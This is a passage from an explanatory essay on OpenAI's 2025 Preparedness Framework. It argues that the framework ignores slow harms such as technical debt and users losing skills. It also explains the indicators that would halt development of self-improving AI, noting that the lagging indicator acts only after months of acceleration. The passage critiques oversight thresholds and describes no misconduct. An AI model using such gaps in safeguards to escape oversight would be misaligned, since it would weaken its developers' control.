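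Some of this neglect follows from which risks developers chose to address. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, tracks a risk only if its harm would be felt immediately or could not be remedied. The harm must also be on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Technical debt and the gradual loss of users' skills would rarely meet both criteria.

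The framework does use a delayed result as one of two criteria for its highest danger level for AI that improves itself. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist (which the framework calls a leading indicator), or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months (a lagging indicator). OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it relied on the lagging indicator, it would apply this rule only after months of accelerated progress.
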